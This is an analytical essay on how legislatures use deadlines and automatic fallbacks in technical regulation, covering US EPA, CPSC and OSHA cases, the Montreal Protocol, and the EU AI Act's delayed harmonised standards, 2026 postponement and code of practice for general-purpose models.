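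Small facilities, such as dry cleaners, are the other comparison. By 2006 EPA had issued only 16 of the 70 standards required for them, though these facilities together produced about a third of toxic emissions. The standards had deadlines, but the law's fallback for missed standards applied only to large facilities. EPA officials told GAO that they had dealt with the greatest risks first. That is a sensible way to order the work, but GAO found that EPA had no reliable data on how far its rules had reduced risk.

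New information may also have contributed. In 1989 EPA published the first national inventory of toxic releases. Companies' own reports showed that they were emitting more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic pollutants into the air each year, according to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*. Figures like that would have put pressure on EPA even under the old law, but they wouldn't have solved the problem of carcinogens with no safe level. Changing the question EPA had to answer therefore probably deserves much of the credit.

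The technology rules also had faults. EPA relied heavily on the regulated firms while writing them, as the study of air-toxics lobbying found, and courts struck down several for being too weak. Congress got the programme moving by writing the list of pollutants itself, but EPA has done little to update it. Since 1990 the agency has removed four substances and added one, a solvent called 1-bromopropane, in 2022.

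### How a hammer clause works: hazardous waste

The best evidence on hammer clauses comes from an American law on hazardous waste. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 told EPA to write rules by April 1978 covering the waste from factory to landfill. EPA issued them between 1980 and 1983, some under court order, according to GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988). Meanwhile, operating waste sites were contaminating soil and groundwater. In 1983 the head of EPA resigned in a dispute over its cleanup programme, and Congress no longer trusted the agency to act on its own.

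In *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, Congress set EPA 76 deadlines and attached hammers to eight of them. The most important concerned land disposal, which mainly means putting waste in landfills, ponds and wells. Congress told EPA to decide which wastes could safely go into the ground and how firms had to treat the others first. It also decided what would happen if EPA didn't, as the main dates for disposal at the surface show:

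| Wastes | EPA's deadline | If EPA missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 1986 | Ban on land disposal |
| Liquids with high levels of metals, cyanides or certain other toxic substances | July 1987 | Ban on land disposal |
| First third of the other listed wastes | August 1988 | Landfills and ponds allowed only with modern liners, and only if the firm certified that it had no practical alternative |
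| Second third | June 1989 | The same restrictions |
| All remaining wastes | May 1990 | Ban on land disposal |
| Wastes that EPA listed after the law passed | Six months after listing | No fallback |

A ban on land disposal would have left many chemical companies with nowhere to put their waste. If EPA set a treatment standard, a company could treat its waste to that standard and bury what was left. Firms that might otherwise have welcomed delay therefore needed EPA to finish the standards. The interim defaults for old chemicals and medical devices had the opposite effect.

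By April 1988, four of the eight hammer deadlines had passed, and EPA had completed the work for three. The fourth covered 150 petitions from firms that wanted their waste taken off the hazardous list. EPA decided 147 in time, and the firms behind the other three lost their temporary exemptions. Of the 62 ordinary deadlines that had passed, EPA had completed the work for only 24, or 39%. Four cases are too few to prove much, because if EPA had a 39% chance of completing each task, it would complete at least three out of four about one time in six by luck.

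The later land disposal deadlines strengthen the case. EPA didn't set standards for all the wastes due in 1988 and 1989, and the milder restrictions took effect for the ones it had missed. The next deadline carried a complete ban, and EPA (1990) announced the last of its five scheduled rules on May 8, 1990, the day the ban would have begun. The rule covered 349 listed wastes, and EPA expected compliance to cost firms $350 million to $440 million a year.

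The six-month deadlines for newly listed wastes had no hammer, and EPA acknowledges in *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* that it also missed those. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, sued, and EPA agreed to a timetable. EPA dealt with those wastes and a separate court ruling in four sets of rules between 1991 and 1998. The comparison is unusually clean because the same office was doing the same kind of work for both sets of wastes, but six months is too short for almost any rule, while EPA had five and a half years for the last of the original wastes.

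Congress also let EPA postpone the ban on a particular waste for up to two years if the country didn't have enough plants to treat it. Individual firms that had contracted for new treatment capacity could get up to two more years. During a postponement, the waste could go only into landfills and ponds that met the newer technical requirements. In 1990, EPA postponed the ban on some wastes until May 1992. This narrow, temporary exception gave firms a legal way to cope with a real shortage, so they had less reason to ask Congress to repeal the ban.

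### How hammer clauses fail

A hammer can make an agency neglect other work. EPA estimated that about 2,500 waste facilities might be leaking, but Congress had set no deadline for cleaning them up, and GAO calculated that the work could take until 2025. EPA also put permit decisions, which had deadlines, ahead of supervising the closure of old landfills, which didn't. The head of its waste office told GAO that she had suspended work on some required listings because they would use too many staff for too little benefit. Ordinary deadlines also contributed to this neglect, but an agency has most reason to protect the work that carries a hammer.

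Hammers can also make an agency rush. The Congressional Research Service describes a case study in which they made an agency act quickly, but senior officials left decisions to junior staff and had too little time to resolve some scientific questions. Even a rule that an agency finishes on time can take years to settle. EPA issued its rule in May 1990, but in 1992 a court held that for some wastes EPA had to address other toxic substances in the waste as well as the property, such as corrosiveness, that made it legally hazardous. EPA had to revise its standards, and in 1996 Congress exempted some of the diluted wastes that the ruling had affected.

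Hammer provisions, which take effect when an agency misses a deadline, sometimes burden the wrong people. Under the 1990 air toxics law, if EPA was more than 18 months late with a standard, each affected facility had to apply to its state for a permit, and the state had to work out a limit for that facility. This would have been a lot of work for firms and states and hardly any for EPA. When the last of these dates arrived, in May 2002, EPA still had not issued standards for 56 categories, which the Congressional Research Service estimated included 84,000 facilities. Businesses expected to spend $10,000 to $50,000 on each full application, or $840 million to $4.2 billion for 84,000 facilities. The true total was probably lower, because GAO later gave 84,000 as the number of large facilities across all industries, including those that already had standards.

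EPA removed most of the pressure. Less than six weeks before the deadline, it issued a rule that let facilities submit a short form on time and the detailed application two years later. The Sierra Club sued, arguing that EPA had no power to change a date set by Congress, and in 2003 EPA replaced the two-year extension with a series of earlier dates. EPA finished the standards in 2004. The hammer may have helped by giving firms a reason to want national standards and giving the Sierra Club a strong case, but it worked much less directly than the land disposal ban.

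A fallback can also be so severe that legislators block it. A clause Congress added to American food law in 1958 forbids additives that cause cancer in people or animals. It isn't strictly a hammer clause, because it applies whether or not FDA misses a date, but it is just as automatic. In 1977, after rats fed large amounts of saccharin developed bladder tumours, FDA proposed to ban it. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and dieters and people with diabetes protested. Within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead, and it kept renewing the suspension. Scientists later concluded that the tumours arose through a process that doesn't apply to humans, and Congress repealed the label requirement in 2000. Congress was right about saccharin, but firms that remember such a case may doubt that the next automatic ban will take effect.

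Congress can also choose a fallback other than a ban. In a 1990 law on food labels, it wrote that if FDA didn't finish its rules within 24 months, the versions the agency had already proposed would become final. This fallback is much more tolerable than a ban because someone has at least considered whether it would work. But it puts little pressure on an agency that likes its own proposal, and the proposal becomes final without being revised in response to public comments. It also fails if the agency never publishes a proposal. Congress has also tried withholding part of an agency's budget, which penalises the agency directly but may leave it with fewer people to write the rule.

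### Safety standards for infant products

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates most household goods in the United States, has worked under two very different sets of terms. In 1981 Congress required it to rely on an industry's voluntary standard if that standard would adequately reduce the risk and most firms were likely to follow it. To issue a mandatory standard, CPSC had to show that the voluntary one didn't meet those conditions, that the benefits of the mandatory standard were reasonable in relation to its costs, and that no less burdensome rule would adequately reduce the risk. CPSC wrote very few mandatory standards under those terms over the next 27 years.

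This left the question to industry with no deadline and made it hard to take back. The approach had some logic, since a voluntary standard that nearly every firm follows can protect people as well as a rule. But CPSC couldn't enforce such a standard against the firms that ignored it, and those firms may well have been selling the most dangerous products.

In 2008 Congress reversed the terms for cribs, high chairs, strollers and other durable products for small children. The U.S. Code now requires CPSC to issue mandatory standards that are substantially the same as the voluntary ones, or stricter if that would further reduce the risk of injury. CPSC had to start within a year and finish standards for at least two product categories every six months, using ordinary rulemaking without the special findings added in 1981.

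The U.S. Congress named twelve groups of products, so on that schedule CPSC should have finished the rules for them by about August 2012. It issued the first two, on bath seats and walkers, in June 2010. CPSC's *Infant Swings* (2012) came out in November of that year, and the rule on safety gates didn't come out until July 2020. But CPSC also wrote rules for products that Congress hadn't named, such as bed rails, and by the end of 2020 it had issued more than twenty rules. Despite the delays, this was a large increase for an agency that had written so few before.

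The new terms were only part of the reason for CPSC's progress. Huge toy recalls in 2007 had embarrassed CPSC, and Congress raised the agency's budget sharply. The task was also unusually easy, because committees at ASTM International, a private standards body, had already written standards for most of these products. CPSC could copy those standards and change the parts it thought were too weak. A similar schedule would have achieved much less where no usable standard existed.

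Copying an industry standard into a rule has its own risks. In 2017 CPSC proposed a mandatory version of ASTM's voluntary standard for inclined sleepers, padded seats in which babies slept at an angle. Two years later Fisher-Price recalled its popular Rock 'n Play sleeper after reports of more than 30 infant deaths. CPSC dropped its proposal, commissioned research and in 2021 issued a much stricter rule. CPSC's *durable infant or toddler products* notes that Congress then banned the sleepers. Finishing the 2017 rule quickly would have given federal approval to a dangerous design, so the delay probably prevented a bad rule, though the sleepers stayed on sale in the meantime.

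The law also keeps the mandatory standards up to date. Since 2011, when ASTM revises a standard that CPSC has adopted, the new version normally becomes binding after 180 days, unless CPSC decides within 90 days that it doesn't improve safety. The product-testing company Intertek (2026) reports that CPSC moved its rules for safety gates and hook-on chairs to ASTM's 2025 versions this spring, with new requirements for batteries and warnings. But ASTM's committees, which include manufacturers, draft every change, and CPSC has only 90 days to find a weakness in it.

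### Workplace exposure limits frozen in 1971

American limits on chemicals in workplace air show what can happen without such a procedure. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave OSHA two years to adopt existing federal and consensus standards without hearings or public comment. In 1971 OSHA adopted limits for about 400 substances this way. Most of the limits came from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private association of workplace health specialists.

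After that, OSHA had to write each new limit through full rulemaking, and its pace fell from hundreds of limits in its first year, when it had the shortcut, to little more than one a year. By 1989 it had issued only 24 standards for particular substances and three more general health standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992). If Congress had left every substance to full rulemaking from the start, most American workers would have had no federal limits for decades.

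But the limits were already three years old when OSHA adopted them, and the law didn't require it to update them. The association kept revising its list as new evidence came in, while the copy in federal law stayed the same. Courts also made it harder for OSHA to catch up. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had argued that no level of exposure was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as was feasible. Under the Court's leading opinion, OSHA first had to show that workers faced a significant risk at the existing limit. OSHA did so and restored the limit of 1 part per million in 1987.

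In 1989 OSHA tried to update the list all at once. It considered 428 substances, lowered the limits for 212, added limits for 164 that had none, left 51 unchanged and raised one, according to OSHA (1993). The limit for carbon monoxide fell from 50 parts per million to 35. Many professional associations supported the update, but some industry groups sued because they thought parts of it were too strict, and unions sued because they thought parts were too lax. The unions had some support from the government's research institute for workplace health. In figures the institute presented, OSHA's limits were always laxer than those the institute recommended, by a median factor of 2.5.

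In July 1992 the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia struck down the entire update. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) explains that the court held OSHA hadn't shown in enough detail that each new limit would address a significant risk and be feasible in every industry that used the substance. OSHA resumed enforcing the old limits in March 1993, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*. The limit for carbon monoxide returned to 50 without any new evidence that the gas was safer than OSHA had thought in 1989.

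OSHA had lowered or added 376 limits in the 1989 rule. At its earlier rate of 24 in 18 years, it would need about 280 years to replace the lost limits one at a time. OSHA has since updated a few important limits, including those for silica in 2016 and beryllium in 2017, but most of the 1971 limits still apply. In 2014 it asked the public for ideas about a faster method, but that request hasn't led to a general update.

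Industry opposition doesn't fully explain this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported updating the limits in 2011, and in 2012 members of the American Industrial Hygiene Association named it as their top policy priority. But people who agree that the list is out of date can still disagree about each new limit, and any firm or union that dislikes one can sue. The old limits survive because they stay in force unless OSHA gathers a large body of evidence to change them.

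This case, the best argument against settling a technical question early, is really an argument against settling it permanently. The 1971 shortcut protected workers from many chemicals much sooner than case-by-case rules would have. Congress's mistake was to let the shortcut expire after two years, leaving no easier way to revise the limits than to write new ones from scratch. A law like the later one on infant products, making the association's revisions binding unless OSHA objected, would have kept the list more current. But it would also have given a private association a great deal of power over every employer in the country, which Congress might not have accepted and courts might not have allowed.

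### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, governments set rules early and then revised them regularly. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy this ozone. Governments first signed a convention in Vienna in March 1985 that committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

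The Protocol set actual limits. Industrialised countries had to hold their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and cut it by half from mid-1998. Developing countries with low use got ten more years. When governments signed in September 1987, scientists still disagreed about what was causing the Antarctic hole, and nobody could say with confidence how deep the cuts needed to be. The negotiators set the first limits and left that question for later.

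They also planned how to answer it. The treaty required expert panels to assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Governments could then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, provided the countries in favour accounted for at least half of total consumption. These adjustments bound every member, including those that voted against them, and national parliaments didn't have to ratify a new text. Cancelling the 50% cut was harder, because the countries in favour had to account for two-thirds of consumption. If governments couldn't agree, the cut would happen.

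Research flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987 linked the ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern latitudes. The first expert assessments came out in 1989, a year early. Governments meeting in London in 1990 replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrialised countries up to January 1996.

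The original 1987 cuts would not have been enough, because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere. Suppose the atmosphere contains 100 units of a CFC, loses 1% a year and gains 6 units a year from emissions. Halving emissions reduces the gain to 3 units, but the atmosphere still loses only 1, so the total keeps rising until it reaches 300. Only a cut of more than 83% would make the total fall. Chlorine would have kept accumulating well into this century if governments had treated the 1987 cuts as final. Waiting until they knew the right answer would have lost them the early cuts and probably much of the pressure on industry.

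That pressure gave producers a reason to invest in substitutes once they knew their market would shrink by half, and a firm with a good substitute could gain from a faster phase-out. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed strict limits for years, but in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which made it harder for producers to escape the limits by moving. In 1990 governments added a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

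Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. In their 2022 assessment, the treaty's scientific advisers expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol is the strongest case for deferral, because governments changed the rules in response to evidence they lacked when they signed, and the change made a large difference. But conditions were favourable. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, scientists could measure ozone directly, and nearly all the new evidence supported stricter limits. Governments also kept the final decision, with expert panels only advising them, so the Protocol is better evidence for having legislators schedule their own review of a question than for having them hand it to an agency.

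The same procedure worked less smoothly for methyl bromide, a pesticide used to fumigate soil. In 1997 governments agreed that industrialised countries would phase it out by 2005, but allowed exemptions for "critical uses" with no practical alternative. For 2005 the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, largely for growers of crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Some growers did lack a good substitute, but growers were also the main source of evidence about whether substitutes would work. The exemptions shrank over the following decade as governments reviewed them each year.

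Adding new chemicals to the Montreal Protocol is slower than tightening limits on old ones, because it takes an amendment that each country must ratify. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments meeting in Kigali in 2016 agreed to cut them, but the United States didn't ratify that amendment until 2022.

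## The EU AI Act: standards that arrived late and dates that moved

The European Union changed its AI Act before the main part of the law took effect. The original text required firms that make "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to meet safety requirements from August 2, 2026. The standards that were supposed to explain how to meet them weren't ready, so legislators postponed the requirements, in most cases until December 2027. The postponement came into force six days before the original date.

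Separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which include frontier AI, began on schedule in August 2025. Firms can meet them by following a code of practice that a small group of independent experts wrote in about nine months.

### What legislators settled and what they left open

Legislators made many of the political choices in the AI Act themselves. They banned practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. They also decided which uses of AI count as high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples.

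The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the firm that develops it and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep records, make human oversight possible and achieve adequate accuracy. The Act describes these requirements in general terms and leaves most of the detail to later documents:

| Document | What it covers | Legal effect | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
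| Harmonised standards | How to meet the requirements for high-risk systems | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission cites them in the Official Journal | One published by October 2026, on quality management |
| Common specifications | The same requirements, in the Commission's own words | Presumption of conformity | No plans to write any as of February 2026 |
| Guidelines | How the Commission reads the Act | Not binding | Some published, others late |
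| Delegated acts | Changes to parts of the Act, such as the list of high-risk uses | Binding, unless Parliament or the Council objects | New ones due by August 2027 |
| Code of practice | Duties for general-purpose models | Firms can use it to show compliance, but it gives no presumption of conformity | Published in July 2025 |

Standards matter most for high-risk systems because the requirements are so broad that two competent engineers could read them quite differently.

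### What a provider can't know without a standard

The Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" (quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, along with how it was measured. The Act doesn't set a minimum or specify which measure to use.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable. A screening tool shortlists 140 people, of whom 82 are suitable. It wrongly rejects 18 people and wrongly shortlists 58, so it is right about 924 of the 1,000, or 92.4%. A tool that rejected everybody would score 90%. The provider could report instead that the tool finds 82% of suitable applicants, or that 59% of the people it shortlists are suitable. All these figures are correct, and without a standard the provider doesn't know which one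 an inspector will care about or how high it has to be.

The provider also has to decide who counts as suitable. If it judges this by a company's past hiring decisions, a tool that copies a prejudiced recruiter will look very accurate.

Human oversight raises similar problems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily and override it. Suppose a recruiter reads all 140 shortlisted applications but none of the 860 rejected ones. The recruiter can overrule the tool's 58 wrong choices but will never see the 18 suitable people it turned away. A standard could require the tool to show recruiters a sample of rejections, or require the provider to test whether recruiters notice deliberate errors. Legislators were this specific only about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where at least two competent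 people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

A provider can still comply without a standard by choosing its own measures and justifying them. For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider checks its own system whether or not a standard exists, so a missing standard causes uncertainty but doesn't block sales. It matters more for biometric systems, where a provider that can't apply harmonised standards generally needs an assessment by a notified body. It can also matter for AI inside regulated products, because some EU product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. A manufacturer can use that option for a high-risk AI product only if standards or common specifications cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

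### How the date moved

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission asked them for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. According to the Commission's revised request, the original covered the main technical areas of the proposed law. The committee therefore began work while legislators were still changing the requirements it was meant to explain. The Commission didn't replace the request with one that matched the final Act until 2025.

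The committee missed its first deadline, in April 2025, and another in August. Two years was optimistic for standards on everything from data quality to cybersecurity, since the same bodies had needed about two years for the much narrower radio equipment standards.

In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. According to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, they found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of each standard and how the standards fitted together. The drafts evidently weren't close to finished two months before the first deadline.

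The Commission also rejected the use of ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, to meet the Act's quality management requirement, although many firms would have welcomed it. The Commission decided that the standard differed from the Act in its purpose and its basic idea of risk. The standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives as well as to others, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. Rejecting the standard probably caused delay, but accepting it would have replaced what legislators had asked for with an existing industry text.

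In October 2025, in what they called an exceptional decision, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked the committee to form a small group of experts already active in it to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would then see the drafts for information and final comments. The bodies aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. By October 2026 they had published only the one on quality management, so the maker of the screening tool still had no finished standard on accuracy.

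On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements as part of a package that ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) describes as an attempt to reduce burdens on business. Accounts give different adoption dates for the amendment because legislators adopted it in stages. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on June 16, and the Council, which represents national governments, followed on June 29. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated July 8. The Official Journal published it on July 24, and it came into force on July 27.

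The amendment postponed the requirements for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, it postponed them by a year, to August 2, 2028. The regulation's stated reasons are late standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities to enforce the Act.

The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission had proposed that the requirements apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, or twelve months after for AI in products. Under that proposal, the dates legislators chose would have been the latest possible ones. Fixed dates are easier for firms to plan around, and they don't give a reluctant committee member a reason to slow the work down. But they rule out the earlier start that the proposal allowed.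 If the standards had arrived on time in late 2026 and the Commission had confirmed them in February 2027, the requirements for hiring tools would have applied in August 2027, four months sooner than they now will.

### What the postponement changed

Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gave itself more time and that the changes are more cosmetic than real. That is mostly right about the requirements, but the extra time has lasting effects.

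The requirements generally don't apply to a system that was already on the market before the start date, unless its design later changes significantly. Suppose a company starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027. Under the original Act it would have had to comply from the first sale, but under the later start date it can keep selling the same version indefinitely without complying. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

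This exception resembles the American ones for old chemicals and medical devices but is narrower. A new model doesn't qualify just because it is similar to an old one, and firms update software so often that many systems will probably lose their exemption within a few years. How many do will depend largely on how authorities interpret a "significant" change, and firms will have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

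Legislators also postponed more than the missing standards justified. The delay covers nearly all the duties in three sections of the Act, including some that need no technical standard, such as an employer's duty to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Legislators could have kept the original date for notices, record-keeping and other simple duties, and postponed only the requirements that were hard to interpret.

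In several places the amendment replaced one deferred question with another. The Commission must adopt delegated acts on where other product laws already give equivalent protection, and publish guidelines on the overlap, by August 2027. It must also publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale by September 2027. Legislators also told it to request, "without undue delay", another set of standards to help firms comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. The Commission therefore has more work in the months just before the new date.

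But legislators acted quickly on a question they considered urgent. In the same regulation, they banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2, 2026, whether or not a standard on safeguards exists by then. A general-purpose image system breaks the rule if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" protections. Authorities and courts will have to work out what "reasonable and adequate" means while the ban is in force.

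### The fallback the Commission didn't use

The Act lets the Commission write common specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't meet the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. Firms that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity as firms that follow a harmonised standard. The missed deadlines of 2025 gave the Commission good grounds to use this power.

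In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it was concerned about the delay but wasn't planning common specifications. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It argued that standards bodies are better at reflecting the state of the art and reaching consensus between industry and other groups.

The Commission may also have doubted that it could do the job faster. A dozen officials can review drafts, but writing tests for accuracy or robustness takes much more work, and many of the best-qualified people already sit on JTC 21. Guidance is an easier substitute, but it doesn't give firms the same legal protection.

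Still, a power that the Commission can use whenever it likes puts little pressure on the standards bodies. A hammer clause would have required the Commission to start writing specifications on a set date. If specifications take a year to write, the Commission would have to start around now to have them ready for December 2027, without knowing whether the remaining standards will arrive.

### A code of practice for the most capable models

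The Act's rules for general-purpose models also began with broad duties. Every provider must document its model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold the Commission can change by delegated act.

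Legislators left the details to a code of practice and set a target of May 2, 2025 for finishing it. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 1,000 people and organisations took part by commenting on drafts and attending meetings. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which most other participants did not.

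The AI Office published drafts of the code in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on July 10, 2025, so outsiders could follow the changes. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to address. The March draft moved it to a list of further risks to consider. Under the final code, signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

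Companies had wanted a shorter list, so the change is consistent with industry influence, but the drafts don't show why it was made. The chairs may also have thought that discrimination depends more on how people use a model than on the model itself, and that other laws deal with it better.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties and find their own way to show that they do.

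For severe risks, the code mostly settles procedure. A signatory must write a safety framework and define levels of risk for its models in measurable terms, such as what a model can do. It must decide in advance which levels are acceptable, and it can't release a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. It must send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market, and must usually let independent outsiders evaluate the model. The code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for some other harms.

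The code leaves companies to give the first answer to the hardest question, which is how much risk is too much. One company might withhold any model that would help a biology student make a dangerous virus, while another might draw the line at a model that would help an experienced virologist. Both could have written a proper framework, although their models could pose very different risks to the public. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models.

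That partly explains why the experts finished so much sooner than JTC 21. They also didn't need every important participant to agree to the text, and the start date for the duties didn't move. The Act added some pressure by letting the Commission write common rules itself if the code wasn't ready by August 2, 2025. The Commission didn't need that power, because it and the member states judged the code adequate on August 1.

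Regulation 2026/1744 has since removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. Legislators explained that codes have limited legal effect and that formal approval wasn't strictly necessary. The Commission must instead publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and providers can rely on a code that is adequate.

The Act allows providers to rely on the code until a harmonised standard is available. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models, and it has no fixed date for doing so. Frontier AI providers may therefore be relying on the code for a long time. That may be an advantage while the technology is changing so fast, since experts can revise a code more easily than a committee can revise a standard, but companies don't have to sign the revised version.

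### Does industry control the standards committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members it had identified in JTC 21 came from companies or consultancies. The Commission holds no official figures, but in its February 2026 reply it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts.

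Both counts could be roughly right. Suppose a committee has 42 company employees, 13 consultants and 45 other members. If the consultants count as industry, industry has 55% of the members. If they count as independent, 58% of the members are from outside industry. Knowing who the consultants' clients are would help, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name them publicly.

Even an accurate count wouldn't establish capture, which requires evidence that industry moved the text away from the public interest. Some members also do far more than others, and the national standards bodies, not the individual experts, vote on the final text. Groups outside industry have a larger role here than they had in the American air pollution rules. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the committee's work on inclusiveness, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working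 group. An organisation for small businesses chairs the group responsible for risk management and quality management. The EU helps pay for this through operating grants, which average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC and cover all their work on standards. The Commission accepts that such groups still struggle with how long and expensive the process is.

The postponement also benefited providers, but there is no public evidence that companies on the committee deliberately delayed the standards. Many of them wanted the standards to protect them from differing interpretations of the Act. The late request, the breadth of the subject and the need for consensus are enough to explain the delay.

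As with most standards committees, outsiders can't compare JTC 21's drafts with the comments on them. Under the standards bodies' rules, working documents shouldn't leave the organisations involved, and the bodies' code of conduct limits what members can reveal about who said what. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It asked for publication of the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and for rules on balance and conflicts of interest like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

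CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to keep people informed. They pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. Anyone can also comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, but by then the committee has made most of its choices, and commenters can't see which alternatives it rejected or why.

The Commission was more defensive, replying that it didn't hold the minutes or know the experts' affiliations, although seven of its officials were registered as observers and some of its staff could use the committee's online platform. It argued that drafts aren't part of EU law until the Commission cites the finished standard, so a 2024 court ruling in favour of public access to harmonised standards doesn't cover them. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.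 It argued that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude AI companies and their technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to ban people with conflicts, but it doesn't justify keeping their employers' names secret.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wasn't fully satisfied. In a letter dated April 30, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the court hadn't decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants. She asked what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

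The inquiry ended on November 25, 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that Anjinho found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. But Anjinho encouraged it to press the bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, which the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on November 27. The decision clears the Commission's supervision of the process but doesn't establish that the standards are free of industry bias. The Commission has yet to complete most of the final reviews meant to catch that bias.

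### Can engineers settle questions of rights?

Critics also object that a standards committee, however open and balanced, is the wrong body for some of these questions. Most harmonised standards deal with matters such as how much weight a ladder must hold. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination, and people affected by a committee's choices about those rights can't vote the committee out. The announcement of the Ombudsman's inquiry pointed out that standards bodies would have to make broader discretionary choices about rights as well as technical ones, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*.

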